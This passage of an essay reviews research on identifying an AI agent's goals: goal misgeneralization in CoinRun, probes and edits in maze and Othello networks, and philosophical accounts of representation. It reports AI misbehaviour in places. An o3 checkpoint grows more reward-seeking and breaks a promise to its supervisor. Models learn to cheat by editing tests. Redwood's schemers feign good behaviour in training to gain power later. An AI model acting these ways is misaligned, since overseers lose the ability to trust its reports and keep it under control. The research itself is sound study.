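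Ward and colleagues' definition also covers instrumental goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could skip any of these steps if that step's result were guaranteed. The definition alone doesn't identify which intended outcome is the final goal, but a further comparison can. If the coffee is guaranteed, the robot has no reason to get beans, but if only the beans are guaranteed, it still has a reason to run the machine. So the robot wants the beans for the sake of the coffee.

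An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utilities or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based only on behavior. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent maximizes expected utility under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Many agents don't meet this condition. For example, an agent that wants truth but ignores all evidence except the results of its own search would not change its behavior when it should, so an observer who relied on the behavioral definition could misread its goal.

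### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment in which a trained agent faced a case where the goal and its surrogate required different behavior. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

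This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A baseline that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could account for the difference, so most of the coins it collected probably lay in its path.

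When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study by Rohin Shah and others, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere.

The coin, the wall and the direction "right" had always gone together in training, so a desire to reach the right-hand end is only one reading of the original agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues compared two others, "move right" and "get to the wall", by letting the agent pass through the end wall. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This favors "move right", but it doesn't show whether the agent had a goal at all or only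 a habit of pressing right and jumping over things.

Two parts of the agent suggested different goals. These were the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An observer who went by the critic would conclude that the agent wanted to be at the wall, but the actor ran straight through it.

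Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues separated different pairs of possible goals. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so color had guided it more than shape. In another maze, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. On the counterfactual account, the agent had come to pursue keys as more than a means to opening chests, provided it could tell that it no longer needed them all.

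The same condition applies to the coin. Ward and colleagues treat placing a coin directly in front of the agent as guaranteeing that the agent gets it. The agent still headed for the end of the level, so they conclude that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. But Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognize it elsewhere. An agent that wanted coins but could recognize them only next to a wall would also have run past this one.

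### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can try to change a language model's beliefs directly. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers. The grader's approval is a surrogate for what the developers want. A model whose goal is approval will behave like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

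Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception in AI systems, tried to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that earns high rewards without representing its grader is not a reward-seeker in this sense.

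Researchers could write in the prompt that the grader prefers one thing and users another, but models may recognize this as a test. In one example, a model chose what the users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on made-up documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, set in a world where the intended belief was true. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so that the model could not just copy the behavior.

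At first they described the preferences of only one authority at a time, and this failed. A model that wanted to please OpenAI's leadership inferred from documents about European law that the leadership must want the same thing. The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other:

1. Choose a feature of the model's answers, such as whether its code puts text in double or single quotation marks.
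2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones.
3. Train another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use double quotes.

If R is the rate of double quotes, the measured gap is

R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

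A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used the difference in log-odds, ln[R/(1 − R)], because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent can't go much lower or higher, respectively.

Højmark and colleagues tested three features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European law as a control that should matter little. To validate the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method identified the right authority for all three versions on short Python tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users on average. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned toward the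 grader.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model became more likely to side with the grader during training, whichever other authority the grader conflicted with. How much it favored one of the other authorities over another changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

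The promise task also gave a result about honesty. The model needed a certain tool to complete some code, but its supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if it promised never to use that tool. Højmark and colleagues trained copies to believe either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

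| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at about the same high rate before the extra training, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favor of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, it rose from 2 points to 15. These averages cover one feature, list-building style, on short Python tasks.

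Growing sensitivity to the grader explains the model's behavior better than growing loyalty to OpenAI's leadership. A loyal model could also side with the grader, because what a company rewards may reveal its wishes better than what its leaders say. But if training had mainly made the model more loyal to the leadership, its preference for the leadership over users and European law should have grown as well, and Højmark and colleagues found little such growth.

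Another limit of the method is that the extra training produces a new model, so results from it apply to the original only if the training changed nothing relevant except the intended beliefs. Accidental differences between the documents could also favor one authority, although they would not easily explain a trend across checkpoints. The evidence for that trend comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. A null result would be hard to interpret, because a model can recall a belief when asked and still fail to use it in a task.

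The method also doesn't show whether approval is a final goal. A model might want approval for its own sake, or only as a way to avoid being modified. Either kind of model would respond the same way to beliefs about the grader, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Their experiment separates approval from what developers want, but it would take another test to separate approval from any further goal it might serve.

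### Why different motives can survive the same training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model explains why such motives are hard to tell apart. In the model, training keeps patterns of thought that lead to actions that get those patterns selected. The AI's actions lead to reward, reward leads to influence on the AI's behavior after release, and that influence has consequences in the world. A motive is fit if the actions it produces during training give it this influence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that can all be about as fit as possible.

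Fitness-seekers want the influence itself or an immediate cause of it, such as reward. Schemers want something the influence leads to. For example, a schemer might want long-term power and behave well in training so that its developers release it. Kludges are collections of motives directed at earlier causes of the influence, such as a liking for code that passes the visible tests and for answers that flatter the user. None of these motives has to concern reward, but together they produce the behavior that training rewards.

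All three families can behave alike throughout training, so rewards can't select between them, and which one emerges depends on what else the training process favors. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one simple goal that applies everywhere, so training might reinforce it in more situations than it reinforces any single habit. But a schemer also has to keep working out whether good behavior still serves its distant goal. If the answer is always yes during training, this extra reasoning is never useful and may fade. These are plausible arguments rather than measurements, and Redwood Research expects real systems to blur the categories.

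The families differ in what they would do if following the surrogate no longer served the goal. In a proposed experiment called an honest test, experimenters give an AI control over its own training in an isolated environment and truthfully tell it so. An AI that wants only reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, while a schemer should refrain because misbehavior might prevent its release. As with Tanaka's number, the response can show what the agent wants only if the agent believes what the experimenters say. Redwood Research warns that developers who trained against bad results might only teach the AI to disbelieve the experimenters.

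### Many habits and no single goal

An agent made of kludges may want neither the goal nor the surrogate, because it has many habits and no single goal. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides similarly argued that organisms carry out the adaptations that helped their ancestors reproduce and do not themselves aim to reproduce as much as possible. Humans like sweet food, for instance, because sweetness was once a good sign of nourishment. People who know that a sweetener contains no calories still enjoy it, so their taste for sweetness doesn't depend on believing that it will nourish them. Langosco and colleagues likewise point out that people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as they can.

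The comparison with AI training is limited because our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness and so could not have aimed at it. A language model may have been trained on a lot of text about graders and training, so it can represent what its training selects for. This makes fitness-seeking more plausible for a language model than for an animal, though it doesn't show that any particular model is a fitness-seeker.

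Suppose the conjecture agent removes an entry when a user gives it a counterexample, ignores proofs such as Haselgrove's, and always keeps conjectures that many people cite. Neither truth nor survival, as a goal, explains all three habits. An observer could say that the agent wants a list of conjectures that are popular or have no known counterexample, but this goal only restates the habits, and the observer would have to revise it for each new habit. In this case, the counterfactual account implies that both original ascriptions are false.

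It can be hard to distinguish such an agent from one that wants truth but has some bad habits. One sign is how it responds when a user points out that two of its habits conflict. An agent that wants truth has a reason to give up whichever habit lets in more falsehoods, while an agent that has only the habits has no such reason and may go on as before or change arbitrarily. Most people are probably somewhere in between, since they correct some habits in light of their goals and leave others alone.

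### Predicting the response from past behavior

A separating case can be dangerous or expensive to stage, so it would help if an observer could predict the agent's response from its past behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how far this is possible under favorable assumptions. The agent must choose whatever maximizes its expected utility according to some causal model of the world. Its beliefs about the effects of each decision must be correct in the environment where it was observed, a condition Bellot and colleagues call grounding. The observer must also have data on every available decision and the resulting utility. They then ask whether the observer can rule out at least one decision in a new environment.

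In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is good in 40 percent of patients. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure is good only because of another drug. The data don't show how the 60 percent of original patients with poor blood pressure would have responded to either treatment if a drug had corrected it. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would fail for these patients and treatment 0 would work, even though treatment 1 seems like the right choice.

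In a case like this, with no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

P₁(good pressure and success) + P₀(good pressure and failure) > 1.

P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under each treatment. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule it out. If 90 percent of patients had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for none, the sum would be 1.8. Even if the remaining 10 percent responded in the opposite way, treatment 1 would be better on average. Data from more environments can narrow the range of beliefs the AI might have. But if the AI learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and the observer doesn't know how the AI interprets the change, the observer can't rule out any decision.

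These results assume that the observer has seen the agent's real utility, which is in doubt when the agent may be pursuing a surrogate. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI has adopted its own idea of health, and the observer knows nothing about how this relates to the measured outcome, past behavior puts no limit on which treatment it will prefer in the new environment. Past behavior does narrow the possibilities if the observer can assume that the AI's idea of health and the measured outcome usually agree. But in the medical example, even if the observer assumes that the AI regards at least 90 percent of successful treatments as successes, the observer can't rule out either treatment. An observer of the conjecture agent is worse off than the doctors, because the agent's whole record fits both goals equally well.

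### When the response misleads

Even a staged test can give the wrong answer, as Ward and colleagues found when they applied their behavioral definition of intention to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user asked the model to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added, "I already know how to make C-4," it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user claimed to know how.

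Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. One is that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. It would then be like a man who plans to murder his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. An agent can fail to see how the facts in front of it bear on its goal, and a test of its goal then shows only that it missed the connection. For the conjecture agent, a user could first check that it can answer questions about L(906,150,257) and about what a positive value implies for Pólya's conjecture. This would help, but as the experiments with false documents showed, a belief that a system can report may still not affect what it does.

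An agent may also respond differently in different contexts. Højmark and colleagues expect that a model might think about graders when it writes code but try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation, so they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. People vary too. A doctor might ignore a misleading blood test on most days, but treat the patient just to improve the number when her hospital is about to publish its results. We could say that she has different goals on different days, or that she always wants healthy patients and sometimes gives in to pressure. To choose between these descriptions, a defender of the counterfactual account has to say which circumstances count. If only calm reflection counts, the account depends on what the agent would endorse, and if every circumstance counts equally, many people would have no settled goal.

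Another possible explanation of GPT-4's refusal is more serious for the account. GPT-4 may have understood the request from the start, but the word "C-4" may have changed how much weight it gave to being helpful and to avoiding harm. The new information would then have altered its goal instead of revealing it. The conjecture agent could change in the same way. If its engineers built it to learn from corrections, the news about Pólya's conjecture might give it a concern for truth that it had never had. It would drop the conjecture, and the account would wrongly imply that it had wanted truth all along.

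The same problem arises in the philosophy of dispositions. C. B. Martin's *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) describes a dead wire connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would carry current if tested, so what a thing would do under test need not show what it is like before the test. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) proposes asking instead, roughly, what would happen if the thing were tested and kept, for long enough, the internal property responsible for its response. For the conjecture agent, the question becomes how it would respond to Tanaka's number if the news left its goal intact. To answer that, an observer needs to know which of the agent's internal states makes it care about truth or survival, and whether the news changes that state.

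## Goals as internal representations

On the representational account, the conjecture agent's internal states determine whether Tanaka's number reveals the agent's goal or changes it. An agent has a goal when one of its internal states represents that goal and the agent chooses actions by comparing their predicted outcomes with that goal. The conjecture agent therefore keeps its goal if the number changes only its predictions, but acquires a new one if the number changes the state that represents the goal.

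The agent as first described has no such state. It runs its search and lists whatever survives, without predicting what the list will be like, so the account ascribes neither goal to it. A planning version could store a description of the list it is aiming for, predict how each available action would change the list, and take the action whose predicted result best fits the description. A thermostat is in between, since it compares a stored target with the current temperature but predicts nothing.

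### Fodor's case for representations

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known defense of this kind of view in *The Language of Thought* (1975). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes his account as an attempt to vindicate the core of folk psychology within a physicalist framework. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires.

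One of Fodor's arguments starts from how people make considered choices. A woman who wants to catch a train believes that she could run, walk or call a taxi. She predicts what each would lead to, ranks the results and acts on the ranking. Most of these results never happen, so they can affect her choice only if something in her stands for them. Fodor concluded that any agent that chooses this way must have a system of internal representations.

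A second argument is that internal representations would explain how the content of a desire can affect behavior. The woman runs toward the station because her desire is a desire to catch a train, but it is puzzling how what a desire is about could affect her muscles. Fodor answered by comparing the mind to a computer, which responds only to the physical form of its symbols. A programmer can arrange the symbols so that the physical steps also make sense as reasoning, as when a program derives "the match is off" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off". If wanting something is a relation to a symbol in the brain, a desire can likewise cause an action that fits its content.

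Fodor later added that anyone who can have one thought can also have certain related ones. For example, anyone who can want the dog to chase the cat can also want the cat to chase the dog. We would expect this if the two desires are made of the same parts in a different order.

### The queen that comes out early

Dennett replied with an example in a 1977 review of Fodor's book. The designer of a chess program had said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

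This could happen if the program looks a few moves ahead and prefers positions in which its pieces can reach many squares. A queen in the center of an empty board can reach 27 squares and a knight only 8, so bringing out the queen often raises the count. The program then behaves as if it wanted its queen out early, although it stores only a rule for counting squares. If the designer's remark was true, an agent can want something that none of its internal states represents.

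Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory requires explicit representations only for attitudes that play a part in reasoning, not for the rules that take an agent from one thought to the next. Someone who infers "the match is off" follows a rule of logic without consulting a statement of it. If she had to consult one, she would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. On this view, "get the queen out early" describes how the program operates and is not one of its thoughts.

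A human player who plans to bring out her queen rejects a pawn move because it would block the queen, and looks for another way out if her opponent closes the first. The program does neither for the sake of the queen. When a rook move scores higher, it plays that move and leaves the queen where it is, which is no loss by its own measure. On Fodor's view, the program does have something like the goal of getting a high score, because it computes and compares scores for the positions it predicts. But a high score is itself a surrogate for winning.

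The reply faces a difficulty, because people also seem to have many attitudes they have never put into words, even silently. Dennett's example is the belief that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, which most people held before anyone asked them. A defender of representations could count such attitudes if the agent would readily form the thought when it mattered. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction between occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, and dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. In a neural network, the activations, which are the values computed for a particular input, would encode occurrent attitudes, and the weights, which training has fixed, would encode dispositional ones. The program's liking for an early queen would still not count, since no position ever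 makes it form the thought.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related doubt, citing a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues in which cells in the brains of mice tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task. They infer that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, and that a search for goals inside AI systems may therefore find nothing. But a state that means "three quarters of the way to the reward" does seem to concern the reward, so the study may support only the weaker conclusion that goals take an unexpected form in the brain.

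### What would count as finding a goal

To show that an internal state represents a goal, an observer would first have to decode from it what the agent is aiming for. Changing the state should then change the agent's behavior as expected if the state represents that goal. The state should also play the same role in many situations, including new ones. An observer who could establish all this would not have to rely on what the agent says about itself.

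Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate these tests with Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes, separate classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time.

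Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this alone does not show that the model keeps track of the board. Its activations might contain only the list of moves, and a powerful probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from the moves. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that the probe would report a different board. The model's moves changed to suit the new board, so it was using the board information. The model also did well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data.

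Othello-GPT passes the tests for a representation of the board, but the board is not a goal. This matters because, as Chalmers explains, a propositional attitude such as a belief or a desire combines a proposition with an attitude toward it. An observer who finds the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system doesn't know whether the proposition is "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even an observer who knows the proposition can't tell from it whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or merely supposes it for the sake of argument. Chalmers notes that research on such attitudes in AI has mostly concerned belief and knowledge.

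Chalmers's long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For the planning version of the conjecture agent, a log might include "believes that Pólya's conjecture survives the search" and "has the goal that every entry be true". Chalmers is willing to use "goal" broadly enough to cover a thermostat's target of 70 degrees, so that researchers can keep such a log without first deciding whether AI systems have minds.

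To tell whether an internal state is a goal or a belief, an observer has to look at how the agent uses it. When the cheese moves, the agent's belief about where it is should change, but its desire for cheese should stay the same and explain why the agent changes direction.

### Cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters, tiny by current standards. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

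Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two places fork, three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4 percent of the time. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Even when the number of steps was the same, the agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. However, an agent with a single goal that gave some weight to both places might behave in the same way, so the case for separate goals depends on what is inside the network.

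About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, Mini and colleagues saw high values that followed the cheese when they moved it. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

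The difference between 40 and 11 percent is good evidence that the channels affect the agent's moves by carrying the location of the cheese. The 11 percent suggests that they also carry something else. We shouldn't expect the 40 percent figure to be near 100, because the first step toward two different places is often the same and the agent sometimes ignores the cheese anyway.

When Mini and colleagues changed one activation out of 32,768, setting a value in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they couldn't send it everywhere. They measured their control over the agent by the probability of each step on the direct path to the target, averaged over the path and then over all target squares. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares with no cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.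 Moving real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

These edits don't clearly change what the agent wants. Someone who wants cheese will go to the kitchen if told it is there, and to the cellar if told it is there instead. Similarly, the edit to channel 55 may have given the network a false belief about where the cheese was without changing its goal. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, and they do represent the location of something the agent often pursues. But whatever makes the agent go there could be elsewhere in the network.

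Alex Turner, one of the paper's authors, tried another kind of edit. He computed a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without cheese. When he subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the agent ignored the cheese. Adding a different vector attracted the agent to the top-right corner in a range of mazes, and the two edits worked together to some extent. This looks more like adjusting the strength of two motives, although subtracting the cheese vector may only have hidden the cheese from the agent, since the vector is the difference between seeing cheese and not seeing it.

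These experiments support only part of the claim that the network represents a goal, as defined at the start of this section. They show that it has a state that stands for a target and guides action, but none shows that it predicts the results of its moves and compares them with that target. The network takes in a picture of the maze and produces a move, and a signal for the location of the cheese could steer it directly, as a smell might steer an insect.

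Other networks may also do the same job differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the work to an agent with several things to collect. It reports that the agent's network marked regions of interest with strongly negative activations rather than developing specialized channels. These activations became much more positive as the agent collected the items in those regions.

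### A language model in a grid world

Language models are much larger, and nobody can pick out the relevant activations by eye. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues examined OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. They gave it a text map showing its position, the walls and a goal square, and asked it to choose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes.

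Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just after it had read the prompt. A nonlinear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 percent of squares, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe often marked several neighboring squares as the goal, but its best guess was, on average, less than two squares from the goal's true location.

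The 70 percent figure supports the claim that the activations contain a rough map, but it doesn't show that the model uses the map to choose its moves. The prompt contains the whole grid, so we would expect some trace of it in the activations. A nonlinear probe can also do more of the reconstruction itself than a linear one can, a worry that Goldstein and Levinstein raise about Othello-GPT.

The model's internal map could explain some of its mistakes. If the goal is directly above the agent but the map places it to the right, a step to the right is wrong on the true grid but correct on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were correct on the decoded one. They take this to show that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If so, this helps separate goals from flawed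 planning, because the observer can read the agent's false beliefs from its activations instead of inventing them to fit its behavior.

Three other facts weaken this conclusion. First, a wrong move can fit a decoded map by chance. When the goal is diagonally across open floor from the agent, two of the four moves are optimal, so many wrong moves would be optimal even on a badly mistaken map. Second, most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, 86.6 percent of them for the smallest grids and 61.1 percent for the largest. Third, the true grid explains the model's behavior better overall. About 87 percent of its moves were optimal on the true grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the decoded one.

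Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may be planning with several possible positions in mind, so a single decoded position misses part of what it represents. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to fit one of them. The 57.9 percent figure is therefore consistent with the model competently pursuing the goal on a faulty map, but is not strong evidence that it does.

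The researchers also used probes to look for plans. Just before the model gave its answer, a probe could predict its next move 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. Before the model had reasoned about the problem, a probe could predict the next move 41.5 percent of the time, and the same kind of probe could predict all of the first five moves 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. This comes closer to the predictions that the representational account requires. But a sequence of moves is not a prediction of where they lead, and the probes don't show that the model compares such a prediction with its target.

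To test whether the model uses what the probes found, Arghal and colleagues ran it on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before its answer, did change the move. In 144 control runs, in which both grids called for the same move, patching changed nothing.

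Patching a single layer failed, which suggests that no one layer carries the information by itself, although Arghal and colleagues tried only three layers this way. Patching every layer succeeded, but it did not isolate a state that stands for the goal. Replacing all the activations for the text of the grid is much like showing the model the other grid, and replacing all of them just before the answer is much like giving it the other answer. In the maze network, by contrast, changing one activation was often enough to redirect the agent.

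Another experiment looked only at behavior. In some grids, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model always fetched it. In others there was no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of the model's few suboptimal moves in these grids, 75 percent went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time.

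These figures show that something besides the goal square influences the model, but not that the model wants keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. It may then treat the key as useful without checking whether there is a door, which would make getting the key a mistaken instrumental goal. To find out, an observer would need to know whether the model predicts that the key will help, which the pickup rate doesn't show.

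### Detecting goal-directedness in general

Another approach is to train a classifier that recognizes goal-directed systems from examples, without first finding a state for any particular goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call a policy goal-directed if it looks like the result of optimizing for sparse rewards, which occur in only a few places. An agent has to plan ahead to reach such rewards. They compare two ways of generating policies, for instance by solving for a sparse reward function or by choosing actions at random. If both are equally likely in advance, their measure is

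G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random) = p / (1 − p),

where p is the probability, according to a classifier, that the policy π came from the first source. If p is 0.8, for example, the policy is four times as likely under a sparse reward function.

In simulated environments with ten states, the most useful sign of goal-directedness was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Goal-directed policies did this less often and kept more options available. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. One copy learned from a single random token in each text, while another learned from every token. A classifier trained on the two copies' activations also distinguished copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed a copy that learned from ten tokens in between.

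It isn't clear that this classifier detects goals. A language model that learns from one random token doesn't have to plan further ahead than one that learns from all of them. It gets less feedback, so the classifier may have detected how much the training had changed each copy. That would explain why the ten-token copy fell in the middle.

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that different systems can pursue cheese by entirely different internal means, and that one system may have several. A classifier trained on some examples then has no common feature to find in the rest. This is a serious problem for a universal detector of goals, but less of one for Mini and colleagues, who studied one network closely and could test their interpretation by editing the network. Even a perfect universal detector would show only that the conjecture agent had some goal, so it would not help to decide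 whether that goal was truth or survival.

### Whether language models have desires

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but are much less sure that the models have desires. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be explained by goals. Some of the best evidence for this stability comes from coding agents, which break a task into smaller ones, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails.

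Several features of such agents count against ascribing desires to them. Users set the agents' goals, but this objection seems weak, since an employee can sincerely want to finish a task that someone else assigned. The agents also often start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to explain if one goal guides it throughout.

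They consider two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the outputs. If so, an observer would still have to distinguish wanting to please the user from wanting to do the task well.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for those who hold that desires are internal representations than for those who, like Dennett, look to behavior. Researchers can inspect every activation in a language model, which they can't do with a human brain. But instability matters on the representational account too. If a state guides a model's actions under one prompt and has no effect under a similar one, it can hardly count as a lasting desire. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

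### Truth or survival inside the agent

Suppose researchers examine the planning version of the conjecture agent and find a state, M, that becomes active whenever the agent judges that an entry belongs on its list. The agent's stored description of the target list requires every entry to activate M. Whenever the researchers switch M off for an entry, the agent removes that entry. M seems to be the kind of state that the representational account requires, but it could stand for either truth or survival.

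In the earlier example of 100 conjectures, eight were false but survived the search. If M is active exactly when a conjecture survives, a probe that reads M as "survives" is always right, and one that reads it as "is true" is right for 92 of the 100. Even the second is far more accurate than the probe that recovered the language model's map. Switching M off doesn't distinguish the two readings either, because the agent would remove an entry that no longer seemed to qualify whether it wanted true entries or survivors.

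If the observer always chose the reading with the higher score, which here is survival, they would choose the surrogate in nearly every case. A doctor's judgment that a patient is healthy may follow the blood test more closely than it follows the patient's health, especially when the test is wrong. We would still say that her judgment is about the patient and that a bad test misled her. If a state always stood for whatever it matched best, it would be hard to explain how an agent could be mistaken in this way.

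The cheese channels raise the same difficulty. During training, the cheese, its picture on the screen and the reward for reaching it always occurred together, so a state that tracked one also tracked the others. Moving the cheese doesn't separate them, because the picture and the reward move with it. An experimenter could show the picture without the reward, but the channels would probably respond as before. This could mean that they represent the picture, or that they represent the reward and wrongly indicate that it is present. Which description is right depends on whether a state's meaning is determined by what causes it, what it was selected for, how the agent uses it or something else.

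## What an internal state is about

The content of an internal state is what the state is about. The planning version of the conjecture agent aims for a list whose entries all activate its state M. If the content of M is truth, the agent wants true conjectures, and M was inaccurate about Pólya's conjecture. If the content is survival, M was accurate about it and the agent got what it wanted. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over how to decide between contents like these, mostly using much simpler creatures as examples.

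### The frog and the bacterium

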